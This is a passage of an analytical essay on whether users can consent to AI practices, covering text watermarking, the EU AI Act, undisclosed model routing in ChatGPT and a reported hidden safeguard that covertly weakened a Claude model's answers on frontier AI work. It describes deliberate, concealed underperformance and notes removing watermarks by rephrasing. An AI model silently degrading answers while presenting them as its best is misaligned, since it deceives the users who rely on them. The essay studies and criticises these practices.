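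Many colour laser printers print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page, which encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Someone who prints an anonymous leaflet on one could be traced through the dots. By contrast, the watermark in an anonymous article written with Claude reveals, at most, that the author used Claude. If Anthropic changed its watermark to encode an account number, readers' interest in knowing that a machine was involved would no longer justify the watermark.

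One weakness of the argument from readers is that most readers can't check for the mark. A newspaper's fact-checker may have access to the detector, but the newspaper's subscribers do not. People determined to deceive can also remove the mark by having a model that doesn't watermark its output rephrase the text. The watermark then remains mainly in the work of people who don't know about it, or who know and have nothing to hide. So there is a good case for marking text without each user's permission, but also a strong case for making sure that users know about the mark.

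Most adults would understand a one-sentence explanation of the watermark, such as "The words Claude chooses contain a hidden pattern that approved organisations can detect, and you can't turn it off." Telling users this does little damage to the watermark, because only the key has to stay secret.

So a user who has read that sentence and goes on using Claude can consent fairly fully to the watermark, if they have a reasonable alternative. But they can't agree in advance to everything that might follow from it. Anthropic plans to give more organisations access to its detector over time, and text that a user publishes today will still carry the mark when it does. Someone might be content for fact-checkers to test their work in 2026 but object to an employer or an insurer doing so in 2030. For users' consent to be meaningful, a company would have to tell them when the list of organisations changed,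 or promise limits on who could join it.

### The duty to mark text in the EU

In the EU, whether AI-generated text carries a mark does not depend on the user's agreement. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and nothing in the provision lets a customer release the provider from it. Consent can be a ground for processing data under the GDPR, but it has no role under Article 50(2). Other parts of the article cover telling people that they are talking to an AI system and labelling certain published content.

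The Act partly answers the biologist by exempting AI systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Proofreading clearly qualifies, but translation is harder to place because it aims to preserve the meaning while replacing the words. Anthropic marks translations and leaves almost no trace in proofread text, mainly because the watermark's key can act only on words that the model chooses.

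The Act does not say how to mark a text, but in June the European Commission published the final version of a code of practice that does (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drafted the code. Signing it is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must still mark their output. By Anthropic's count, around 190 organisations have signed. Both the Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have assessed the code as adequate, so companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

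According to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, signatories to the code can attach digitally signed labels to files and put a watermark that is hard to remove into the content itself. They may also log what their models generate, which suits text, but under the code, logging is only a supplement and does not satisfy the law by itself.

The law also requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as technically feasible", and a study published by the European Commission (2026) in May judged existing techniques for text promising but immature. Lawmakers have therefore obliged companies to mark people's writing before anyone can say reliably how often detectors will be wrong. A public rule doesn't need each person's consent, but it does need to be accurate enough to justify its burden. If schools begin to punish students based on a detector's result, the finding that a detector can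 flag a third of unmarked code will matter far more than whether the students ticked a consent box.

The argument from law is weaker for a Claude user in Ohio, because no American legislature required the watermark and the user had no vote on the European rule. Anthropic marks their text because it lacks a durable way to limit the watermark to Europe, which explains the practice but does not by itself justify it to someone outside Europe. To justify it, the company has to rely on the interests of readers, which matter as much in Ohio as in Berlin, and on having told its users openly. OpenAI's decision to start with the EU suggests that a regional limit is at least worth attempting. If it works, Anthropic will find it harder to defend a watermark that Americans can't turn off.

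## Can users consent to filters and model switches they are not told about?

Unlike a watermark, which leaves the quality of an answer unchanged, a filter can withhold the answer or replace it with a worse one. Users who don't know this has happened can't do much about it.

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot to speed up a program that trains a model across hundreds of chips, and a safety classifier flags the request. If the product shows a refusal, the engineer can reword the question, complain, or open a rival product within minutes. If the company instead sends the request to a weaker model and shows a notice, the engineer gets some help and knows that better help may be available elsewhere.

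The company could also let the chosen model answer, make the answer worse, and say nothing. The engineer gets plausible code and has no reason to suspect it. They might spend a week testing it, decide the idea was bad, and drop it. They don't complain, because nothing seems to have gone wrong, and they don't go elsewhere, because they think they are already using the best model available.

Notices also help people who never see one. If a product always announces its switches, an engineer who sees no announcement knows that the model they chose answered normally. If a company quietly weakens answers, anyone whose answers might be weakened can no longer be sure of this.

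### ChatGPT and the emotional message

In September 2025 OpenAI began switching models in ChatGPT without showing a notice. Users still got a full answer, but not always from the model they had picked.

OpenAI had outlined the plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently and been harder to manipulate.

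On 27 September users examining the technical data behind their chats found that some messages were going to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. ChatGPT switched models for one message at a time and would name the active model only when asked.

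In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user writing as Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with a ChatGPT persona called Nexus. The request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router reacted to affection, not danger. One user's chats are limited evidence for that conclusion, and a single pair of messages can't show whether the praise or the name made the difference. But The Decoder reported that other users got similar results.

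Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened, and compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house.

OpenAI had a serious reason to treat some conversations differently. It reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. Those gains came from updating ChatGPT's default model, not from the switch, but they suggest that the choice of model can matter a good deal to someone in crisis. Telling a desperate person that a classifier has flagged their message might also make things worse.

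Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking, and a company could defend switching models for someone in acute crisis on similar grounds. That defence does not cover a calm adult who thanks a chatbot by name. It also does not explain why ChatGPT could not print the model's name under every answer, which would reveal the switch without commenting on anyone's state of mind. Relying on users to ask was a poor substitute because the switch lasted for one message, so the usual model might have answered the question "which model are you?"

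Even a user who had read and agreed to the September announcement would soon have been out of date. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), sensitive messages sent to GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model were going to GPT-5 Instant, for speed, instead of to a reasoning model. Within two months, OpenAI had also described a broader trigger for the switch.

Programmers ran into the same problem in February 2026. A subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on the logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The subscriber reported this in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The posted log includes no reason for the switch. OpenAI was rerouting some Codex users because of cybersecurity checks, and had begun doing so before its notices to users were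 ready. A message in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* described OpenAI's plan to add them, with a link for verifying an account and regaining the better model.

### Claude Fable 5 and the fourth safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and said in its launch post that it would discuss each of the model's new safeguards in turn. It described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers, and promised to tell users about every fallback. But it described a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card.

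Anthropic has since removed the original description, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted it at length. The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. It would "not be visible to the user". Instead of switching models, Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness by methods such as these:

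- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of newly trained numbers to the model to change how it behaves.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

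The official card still gives Anthropic's reasons for a safeguard on this topic. Anthropic worried that Claude would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also stop those most willing to break the terms.

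The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the suspicion that companies talk about safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an effort at Anthropic to build an AI scientist, imagined the model turning "a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research.

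Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and so works in the targeted field, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust a model that became less capable without notice. Of the objections raised, this one matters most for consent. Lambert found the cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, because users were told when the filters had acted. He asked why Anthropic had not built a visible classifier for AI research too.

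On 10 June, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The next day it revised the system card. Requests flagged on this topic would now get the same visible fallback as those on cybersecurity and biology. Lambert welcomed the speed of the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on it, and came back on 1 July.

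The revised card mentions the old safeguard mainly in a chapter on model welfare. Early prototypes had made Claude fail repeatedly at reasoning, and Anthropic recorded signs of apparent distress, which it did not find in the version it launched. Before launch, it had also given Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Anthropic says it resolved the central concerns that Claude Mythos 5 raised. It did not interview users, whose work the safeguard would affect, and gave them two paragraphs in the card.

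### What it would have cost to find the two paragraphs

A plain-text copy of Anthropic's card runs to about 517,000 characters. The time needed to read it follows from the speed that McDonald and Cranor used for privacy policies:

- 517,000 characters ÷ 6 (an average word and the space after it) ≈ 86,000 words.
- 86,000 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 344 minutes, or about 5.7 hours.

The estimated reading time for the card is about 26 times that of the average AI privacy policy. The estimate is probably too low, since much of the card consists of technical results, which take longer to read than ordinary prose. The two paragraphs on the hidden safeguard had about 145 words and take 35 seconds to read, but few people would have looked for them because Anthropic's launch post had seemed to cover all the new safeguards. A sentence about the hidden safeguard in that post would not have revealed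 anything secret, since the card was already public.

### Three requests in ten thousand

If the safeguard had affected everyone equally, a rate of 0.03% of requests would have meant about two weakened answers a year for a person who sent 20 messages a day. But Anthropic expected the affected requests to come from very few organisations, so most people would never have got a weakened answer, and a few could have got many.

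The share of these organisations' requests that the safeguard affects depends on how much they use Claude, which Anthropic did not disclose. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, in proportion to their number, the safeguard would affect 0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30% of their requests. If they sent 1% of the traffic, it would affect 3%. An engineer who worked on training systems all day would see a higher rate than the organisation's average, because colleagues in sales or accounting would rarely trigger the filter.

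Suppose the rate for one engineer was 30%, that weakened answers looked poor half the time, and that normal answers looked poor one time in ten. Out of 100 answers, 30 would be weakened, and 15 of those would look poor. Of the 70 normal answers, 7 would look poor. So the safeguard would have weakened about two thirds of the poor-looking answers (15 of 22) and nearly a fifth of the answers that looked fine (15 of 78). The engineer would have to doubt every answer, even though the average rate was 0.03%.

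People outside the field would have had doubts too, since they could not see where the field ended. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that if people worried about 3% of queries, even needlessly, that would be much worse than a visible switch to another model in 0.3% of cases. His percentages are illustrative, but the comparison is fair, because a visible filter mostly affects the people it stops, and they still get an answer from a capable model.

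### Narrower because hidden?

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it withdrew it. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time. It said an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly with very few false alarms.

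An attacker can submit fifty versions of a request to a visible filter and see at once which ones pass. If the filter is hidden, every version returns something plausible, and the attacker has to work out which answers are any good. To withstand probing, a company running a visible filter also blocks requests that fall well short of dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and says it deliberately includes requests it knows are probably harmless. A hidden filter needs a smaller margin, so it should affect fewer innocent users.

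Anthropic's launch figures fit this account but can't confirm it. The visible filters triggered in just under 5% of sessions, while the hidden one triggered on 0.03% of traffic. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the visible filters covered much larger subjects, including almost all of biology.

Later events suggest a visible filter can become precise if a company takes the time. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months after the launch, Anthropic reported that it had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier, retrained it, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The filter stayed visible throughout. Anthropic had chosen to hide its safeguard on frontier model development for the sake of precision and speed. By September, three months later, it counted that topic among the three categories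 where its classifiers raised the fewest false alarms.

In June Anthropic could have launched with a clumsy visible filter on this topic, as it did for biology, or delayed the launch until it had a better one. Hiding the filter spared some users a false alarm and the company some complaints, but it harmed the users whose answers it weakened, because they could not know to look elsewhere.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim about false alarms either. A user who gets a notice by mistake can press "Send feedback", and Anthropic says such reports help it narrow the filters. With the hidden safeguard, a cancer researcher whose training code the filter mistook for frontier work would have seen only a disappointing answer. Anthropic would therefore have had few complaints to check its own tests against.

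The hidden design may also have been weakest against its main targets. A rival laboratory can run the same problems through several models and notice when one does unusually badly on training code, and it could learn from the card what to look for. An individual researcher has no such testing programme and would be more likely to accept the weakened answer. But testing would take even a well-equipped laboratory time and money, and that delay alone might have made the safeguard worthwhile.

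Zvi thought the hidden weakening was unacceptable but saw some hypocrisy in the outrage. Every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways that users can't see, mostly through training. If a company trained a model to be bad at a subject and said nothing, users would know just as little, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a limit built in by training affects every user, and reviewers and benchmarks can detect it. The Fable 5 safeguard applied only to the requests it flagged, and on those the company knew it was holding the model back and let the user believe otherwise.

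Anthropic doesn't have to help anyone build a rival to Claude, so it can openly refuse such requests. Users can also agree to fallbacks, and if a fallback is visible, they can reconsider each time. They can edit the message and try Fable again, continue with Opus, or leave. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation until they decide what to do.

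Hidden weakening takes those choices away even from someone who has read the two paragraphs and accepted them. They may have agreed that Anthropic could hold Claude back on certain topics, but they can't act on that knowledge because they don't know which answers to discount. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus, and since no other model took over, they would presumably also have paid the Fable rate for an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. It is harder to say whether a person can agree in advance to not knowing which answers are weakened, if the company announces its limits honestly.

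The visible design also has drawbacks. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those flagged as frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its filters. This makes it more expensive to send many versions of a request, but innocent users also pay when they are refused. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages, attached files and its memory of earlier chats, so text the user never typed may trigger a notice, and the user may struggle to work out which text was responsible.

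## Can people consent to being kept partly in the dark?

Anthropic could have told every Claude Fable 5 user, on the first screen, that it would weaken some answers about building frontier models without saying when. It is hard to say whether a user who read that and carried on would have given valid consent. Consent seems to require disclosure, but some practices stop working once a company discloses everything about them. For example, an engineer who knows that an answer has been weakened will throw it away.

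People often agree not to know things. Poker players accept that the others will bluff, and office workers accept that their IT department will send them fake phishing emails without saying when. They know what kind of thing others will hide from them, but not the particulars. This is second-order consent, an agreement that someone may keep certain things from you, within stated limits. A chatbot user who gives it has been told about the practice and has agreed not to be told each time it happens.

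People never know everything about what they consent to. A patient who agrees to an appendix operation doesn't know which nurse will be in the room, but this is harmless because the nurse's name wouldn't change the patient's mind. The difficulty with a hidden practice is therefore whether a general description can tell people everything that would change their minds. Medical researchers have worked on this question longer than anyone else.

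### Trials that hide the treatment

In a double-blind drug trial, some volunteers get the drug and others get a placebo, a dummy that looks the same, and neither they nor their doctors know who has which. If they knew, their hopes would affect how they felt and what they reported. Researchers explain this before anyone signs up, so, as Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) point out in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, they withhold which treatment each volunteer gets without lying about it.

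The volunteers have several protections. They can leave at any time. An ethics committee approves the plan, and in large trials an independent board usually looks at the results as they come in and can stop the trial early. Someone also holds the list of who got which treatment, so a doctor can look it up in an emergency.

Ethicists usually add that experts must be unsure which treatment in a blinded trial is better. Many patients would accept random assignment between two promising drugs but refuse it if their doctor knew one was inferior. A company that deliberately weakens an AI's answer already knows which version is worse, so blinded trials are a poor precedent for it.

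Some studies of the placebo effect go beyond withholding information and lie to participants. In the "balanced placebo design", researchers tell half the participants that they will get a drug and the other half that they will get a placebo, then give some people in each half the opposite, so two of the four groups are lied to. Comparing the groups lets researchers separate the drug's effect from the effect of expecting it. Researchers had used the design on healthy volunteers with alcohol, caffeine and nicotine, but Miller and colleagues knew of no trial that had used it on patients.

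### Agreeing to be misled

Miller and colleagues proposed "authorised deception" for studies that mislead volunteers. The consent form tells volunteers that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", and that an ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the main risks and benefits accurately. The investigators promise to explain everything at the end. Volunteers can then decide whether to join knowing that the study involves deception, though not what the deception is.

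Psychologists already had a different safeguard, which was to reveal the deception afterwards, though by then it was too late for people to refuse. Miller and colleagues think this is not enough because it doesn't undo the wrong, just as compensating someone for an injury doesn't mean their rights weren't infringed.

One objection to warning people about deception is that it will make them suspicious and ruin the result. Martin and Katz tested this on 40 adults, mostly students, in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*. They told participants that a plain moisturiser was a new painkilling cream called Alevocaine, rubbed it on one patch of each person's forearm and an ordinary cream on another, and applied painful heat to both. At first they secretly lowered the heat on the "painkiller" patch so that the cream seemed to work. Then they applied the same heat to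 both patches and asked for pain ratings out of 10. Half the participants had read the warning that Miller and colleagues recommend and heard the experimenter read it aloud.

The fake painkiller reduced pain by 1.05 points among people who had the warning and by 1.40 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody in either group declined to take part or withdrew their data afterwards. Nine people with the warning and seven without wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug.

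Forty people are too few to show that the warning had no effect. Judging from the spread of the ratings, the difference of 0.35 points has a standard error of about 0.6, so the warning could have cut the placebo effect by more than half, or strengthened it. The experiment does show that the placebo effect persisted, since the warned group still felt clearly less pain under the fake cream.

The two groups also differed in whether they wanted a warning. Of the 20 people who were warned, 13 clearly preferred it, and several said they would otherwise have felt angry or cheated. Of the 20 who were not, only 3 wished they had known, and 10 thought a warning would have biased their answers. People may come to see whichever arrangement they have just experienced as the right one. If so, a company can't defend its silence by reporting that users who found out later didn't mind.

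The experiment's conditions were more favourable to meaningful consent than those of AI products. An experimenter read the warning to each person in person, whereas Anthropic put its warning in a 319-page document. The deception also ended within one session.

Miller and colleagues defend authorised deception in research partly because a researcher isn't there to treat the volunteer. They object much more strongly when a patient's own doctor deceives them. In one study they criticise, the regular gastroenterologist of 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome inflated a balloon in their rectums and gave them all placebos described as effective drugs. A company that sells answers to users is closer to the doctor's position than the researcher's, because the users have come for help.

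Even people who know the field disagree about when deception is acceptable. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* reports interviews with potential participants and clinicians. Only one interviewee, a psychiatrist, thought deception was wrong in all research, but they reached no consensus on any specific way of deceiving participants.

### Agreeing to research that nobody has planned

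People can also consent to something whose details nobody knows yet. Biobanks store blood, tissue and health records for studies that researchers will design years later. UK Biobank, for example, holds samples from about half a million volunteers, who agreed to health-related research in general. Lawyers and ethicists call this broad consent.

Researchers like broad consent because asking every donor again for each new study takes a lot of time and money, and donors who don't reply leave gaps in the data. But *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, an interview study, found that patients with experience of advising on research were critical of broad consent. Someone who agreed to "health research" with cancer in mind may feel differently about a study of inherited intelligence.

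The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm suggested asking people how they want to give consent, which they call meta-consent. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes how a participant might say yes to cancer research and no to diabetes research, approve a single project, or allow unspecified future use. Participants can change these choices over their lifetime. People who choose narrowly get a message about each new use, while people who want no further contact may miss studies they would have liked to join.

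Researchers in Denmark have tried out the idea with a smartphone app (*Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*), and Cumyn, Barton and colleagues put it to focus groups in Quebec (*Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, 2021). A chat company could copy it fairly easily. One user might let the company use their chats for fixing faults without asking, but require it to ask each time before training a model on them and never to include them in a sale. Another might allow any use. Both would have chosen which uses they aren't told about.

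Chat data is harder to withdraw than a blood sample. A biobank can destroy what remains of a sample when a donor withdraws. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that once personal data has trained a model, a person who withdraws permission can't in practice remove the data's influence without retraining the model. They also argue that people can agree to the first use of their data but not to every output it might later make possible. Meta-consent doesn't solve that problem, though it would let a cautious person refuse training from the start.

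### Four conditions for agreeing not to know

Where second-order consent works, whoever asks for it names the kind of behaviour, states its limits, and leaves people able to refuse without serious hardship. Either someone independent can also check what happens, or the person learns the hidden facts later. Cases that lack one of these conditions show why each matters.

According to Miller and colleagues, researchers in one asthma study did not tell patients that they might be deceived. The researchers told patients by phone that they wanted to know how asthma medicines help, including whether telling people about a drug's effects changed their response, but did not mention placebos. They then gave the patients salt water to inhale and falsely described it as a drug that would open or narrow their airways. The researchers reported that every patient had given informed consent. But a patient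 can agree to a study of what doctors say about drugs without agreeing that a doctor may lie. In the same way, a user who accepts that a company may limit its service has not accepted that the company may present a deliberately poor answer as its best.

The case of the Havasupai, a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon, shows what can happen when consent has no firm limits. In the early 1990s, members of the tribe gave blood to Arizona State University researchers, hoping for help with the diabetes that was common among them. The consent form covered research into the causes of "behavioural and medical disorders", a very broad phrase. Researchers went on to use the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the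 dispute and returned the blood. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* proposes narrower wording, in which researchers tell volunteers that they may be misled about how effective a pill is, but not about anything else.

Consent also requires that people be able to refuse. *Informed consent and registry-based research* discusses Denmark's register of circumcisions, which researchers could use without asking the families, and warns of stigma and social pressure on the groups concerned. A Jewish or Muslim family could stay out of a complete register only by giving up the practice or hiding it, so telling them about the register would inform them without giving them a real choice. Refusing a chatbot is usually far easier, but it becomes harder for someone whose employer has built their job around it.

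Without a check, people have only a promise that the other three conditions are met. A volunteer in a blinded trial relies on the ethics committee and on the list, kept in a safe, of who received which treatment. Learning the facts later also lets people repair the damage. An engineer who discovers after a month that the AI weakened an answer can run the experiment again, which an auditor's clean report would not help them do. Facebook's users in 2012 had neither a check nor an explanation afterwards.

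### One week on Facebook

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the emotional tone of news feeds. One test left out some posts containing positive words, and a parallel test left out some containing negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, who published the experiment in 2014, explained that each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing of the feed. Users could still find the post on their friend's own page. When Facebook left out positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by less than half as much.

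The effect on a typical person was tiny, so most of the anger was about the principle. The researchers had relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy, but the company added the word "research" to its terms only in May 2012 (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*). Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and improve its services, whether or not the policy contained that word.

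No outside body reviewed the experiment on the users' behalf. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research, but was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

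*The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* compares Facebook with the dating site OkCupid, which showed some badly matched pairs a false score to see whether they would get on. OkCupid later sent those users their true scores, which was better than what Facebook did, but like Facebook, it had not warned them beforehand.

Facebook could have obtained something close to second-order consent with a short notice: "We sometimes change what a random group of people see in their feed, to learn how it affects them. We won't tell you while it is happening, but you can opt out." Users would not have known when the experiment was running, so it would probably have found the same result, just as the placebo effect persisted in Martin and Katz's study.

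### Do people object to the secrecy or to the experiment?

Outrage is an unreliable guide to whether a company has wronged anyone. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants to cut infections by reminding doctors of a list of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the list on doctors' badges, and gave that decision an average rating of 3.93 out of 5. Others read that the director put the list on a poster, and rated that 4.35. A third group read that the director would randomly assign patients to the badge or the poster to see which worked better, and rated that 2.74.

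Meyer and colleagues got a similar result with two approved blood pressure drugs labelled only "A" and "B", so nobody had a reason to prefer either. In the experiments where they analysed comments, 18% of people judging a test complained that patients had not consented or been notified. Fewer than 1% of people judging a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

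Other researchers dispute how general this aversion is. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies and found it only in the one that copied the original exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, answered that the other six had changed so many details at once that nobody could tell which mattered. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option. Suppose one person in ten objects to policy A and a different one in ten objects to policy B. Then one in five will object to a test of both, even if nobody minds testing itself. This can't explain everything, since in the blood pressure study the test drew more objections than the two policies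 combined.

If a company may change a filter for all its users without asking, it arguably needs no special permission to change it for half of them and compare the results. Google's watermark trial fits this argument, because giving everyone the text with or without the watermark would have been acceptable. Facebook's experiment fits it less well, because hiding cheerful posts from all users to see whether they became gloomier would also have been objectionable.

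### Could the company say it out loud?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one philosophical test for secret practices to an appendix to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. He had in mind plans that must stay secret because everyone would resist them if they knew, such as a ruler's intention to break a treaty when it suits him.

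Taken literally, the test would rule out unmarked police cars, because drivers who could identify them would slow down only near them. Most people would instead apply the test to the practice of using unmarked cars, which the police can announce and the cars still work. As Kant saw, passing the test doesn't prove that a practice is right, because someone powerful enough has no need to hide. A dominant AI company, for example, could announce almost anything and keep its customers.

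John Rawls, the American political philosopher, made publicity a condition on principles of justice, meaning that people must be able to accept them knowing that everyone else does too. His earlier essay *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) contains an example closer to AI products, an imagined institution called "telishment" in which officials may secretly frame an innocent person when they think this will deter crime. People who knew of the institution would wonder whether each convict was guilty. Silent weakening has a similar effect on a much smaller scale, since users who know about it have reason to doubt even the answers that have not been weakened.

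Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, took the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that if total happiness is what matters, an act may be right when done in secret and wrong when done openly, because the public example would do harm. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their results must accept that secrecy is sometimes right. Brad Hooker, who also gives weight to results, replies in *Publicity in morality* that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance.

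A company could borrow Sidgwick's argument and say that if a hidden filter prevents a catastrophe that a visible one would let through, the good done outweighs the deceit. The argument may sometimes succeed, but it doesn't rest on consent. Nobody can agree to a rule whose existence is secret, so a company that relies on Sidgwick can't also claim that users consented to the filter by signing up.

Sissela Bok objects that people who deceive are bad judges of whether their deception is justified. In *Lying* (1978), she argued that they exaggerate the good their lies will do and overlook the damage to trust, so they should have to justify the practice to reasonable people, including those who might be deceived. In *Secrets* (1982), she added that secrecy harms the secret-keepers' judgement because it shuts out criticism. The Fable 5 episode supports her argument. Anthropic had discussed its hidden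 safeguard internally before launch and was satisfied with it, but changed its mind within two days of outsiders reading about it.

### Secret keys and secret practices

Cryptographers have a rule for deciding what needs to stay secret. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Too many people know how a cipher machine works for its design to stay secret, and an army can change a key in minutes but can't quickly replace its machines. Modern encryption follows this principle, and its standard methods are public.

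The principle distinguishes secret keys from secret practices. A watermark with a secret key easily satisfies it, because Anthropic can describe the method publicly without helping anyone forge the mark. In a blinded trial, the list of who got which pill is like the key. It is small and temporary, and someone other than the patient holds it for a stated purpose.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits safety classifiers less neatly. They have no key, and an attacker who knew exactly how one scored messages could word messages to avoid detection, so companies have a reason to keep thresholds private. But that is not a reason to hide the filter's existence or the topics it covers. Similarly, Anthropic published its method for silently weakening answers and hid only which answers it had weakened. Kerckhoffs's principle allows that secret, but users most need to know which answers were weakened, so the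 principle can't settle what they may reasonably agree to.

A company could still seek real consent to silent weakening by naming the practice on the first screen, confining it to one topic, letting an outside auditor count the false alarms, and telling each user after a month which answers it had weakened. Attackers would then wait a month, instead of seconds, to learn the result of each attempt. Few engineers working on that topic would agree to these terms. Miller and colleagues rightly answered a similar worry, that warnings might put volunteers off, by arguing that if people refuse once they know, that is a reason to doubt the practice rather than to stop telling them.

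The table applies the four conditions to practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. For silent weakening, it describes the Fable 5 safeguard as Anthropic launched it.

| Behaviour | Kind named | Limits stated | Refusal at bearable cost | Independent check, or told later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Yes, but in documents few people open | Partly: storage periods are public, with open-ended exceptions for legal and security reasons | Users can refuse training but not safety scanning; most can leave | Regulators can investigate; users don't learn of flags |
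| Watermarking | Yes, in public announcements | Partly: Anthropic rules out identifying the user, but more organisations will get the detector | No off switch in Claude; users can choose another product | Approved organisations can test a text; its author usually can't |
| Announced fallback | Yes | Topics public, thresholds private | Yes: users can reword, pause or leave | The user learns at once |
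| Silent weakening | Only in the system card | Topic and methods in outline | Hardly: users can't tell which answers to reject | Neither |

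## Would mandated disclosure repair consent?

If users don't know what an AI product does with their messages, legislators can order the company to tell them. Lawmakers have used this technique, called mandated disclosure, very widely. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred disclosure duties in the statutes of only three American states. Pawnshops, dog breeders, art dealers and hospitals all have them. The paper concluded that the technique regularly fails. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote that disclosure "cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

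### A long chain of things that must go right

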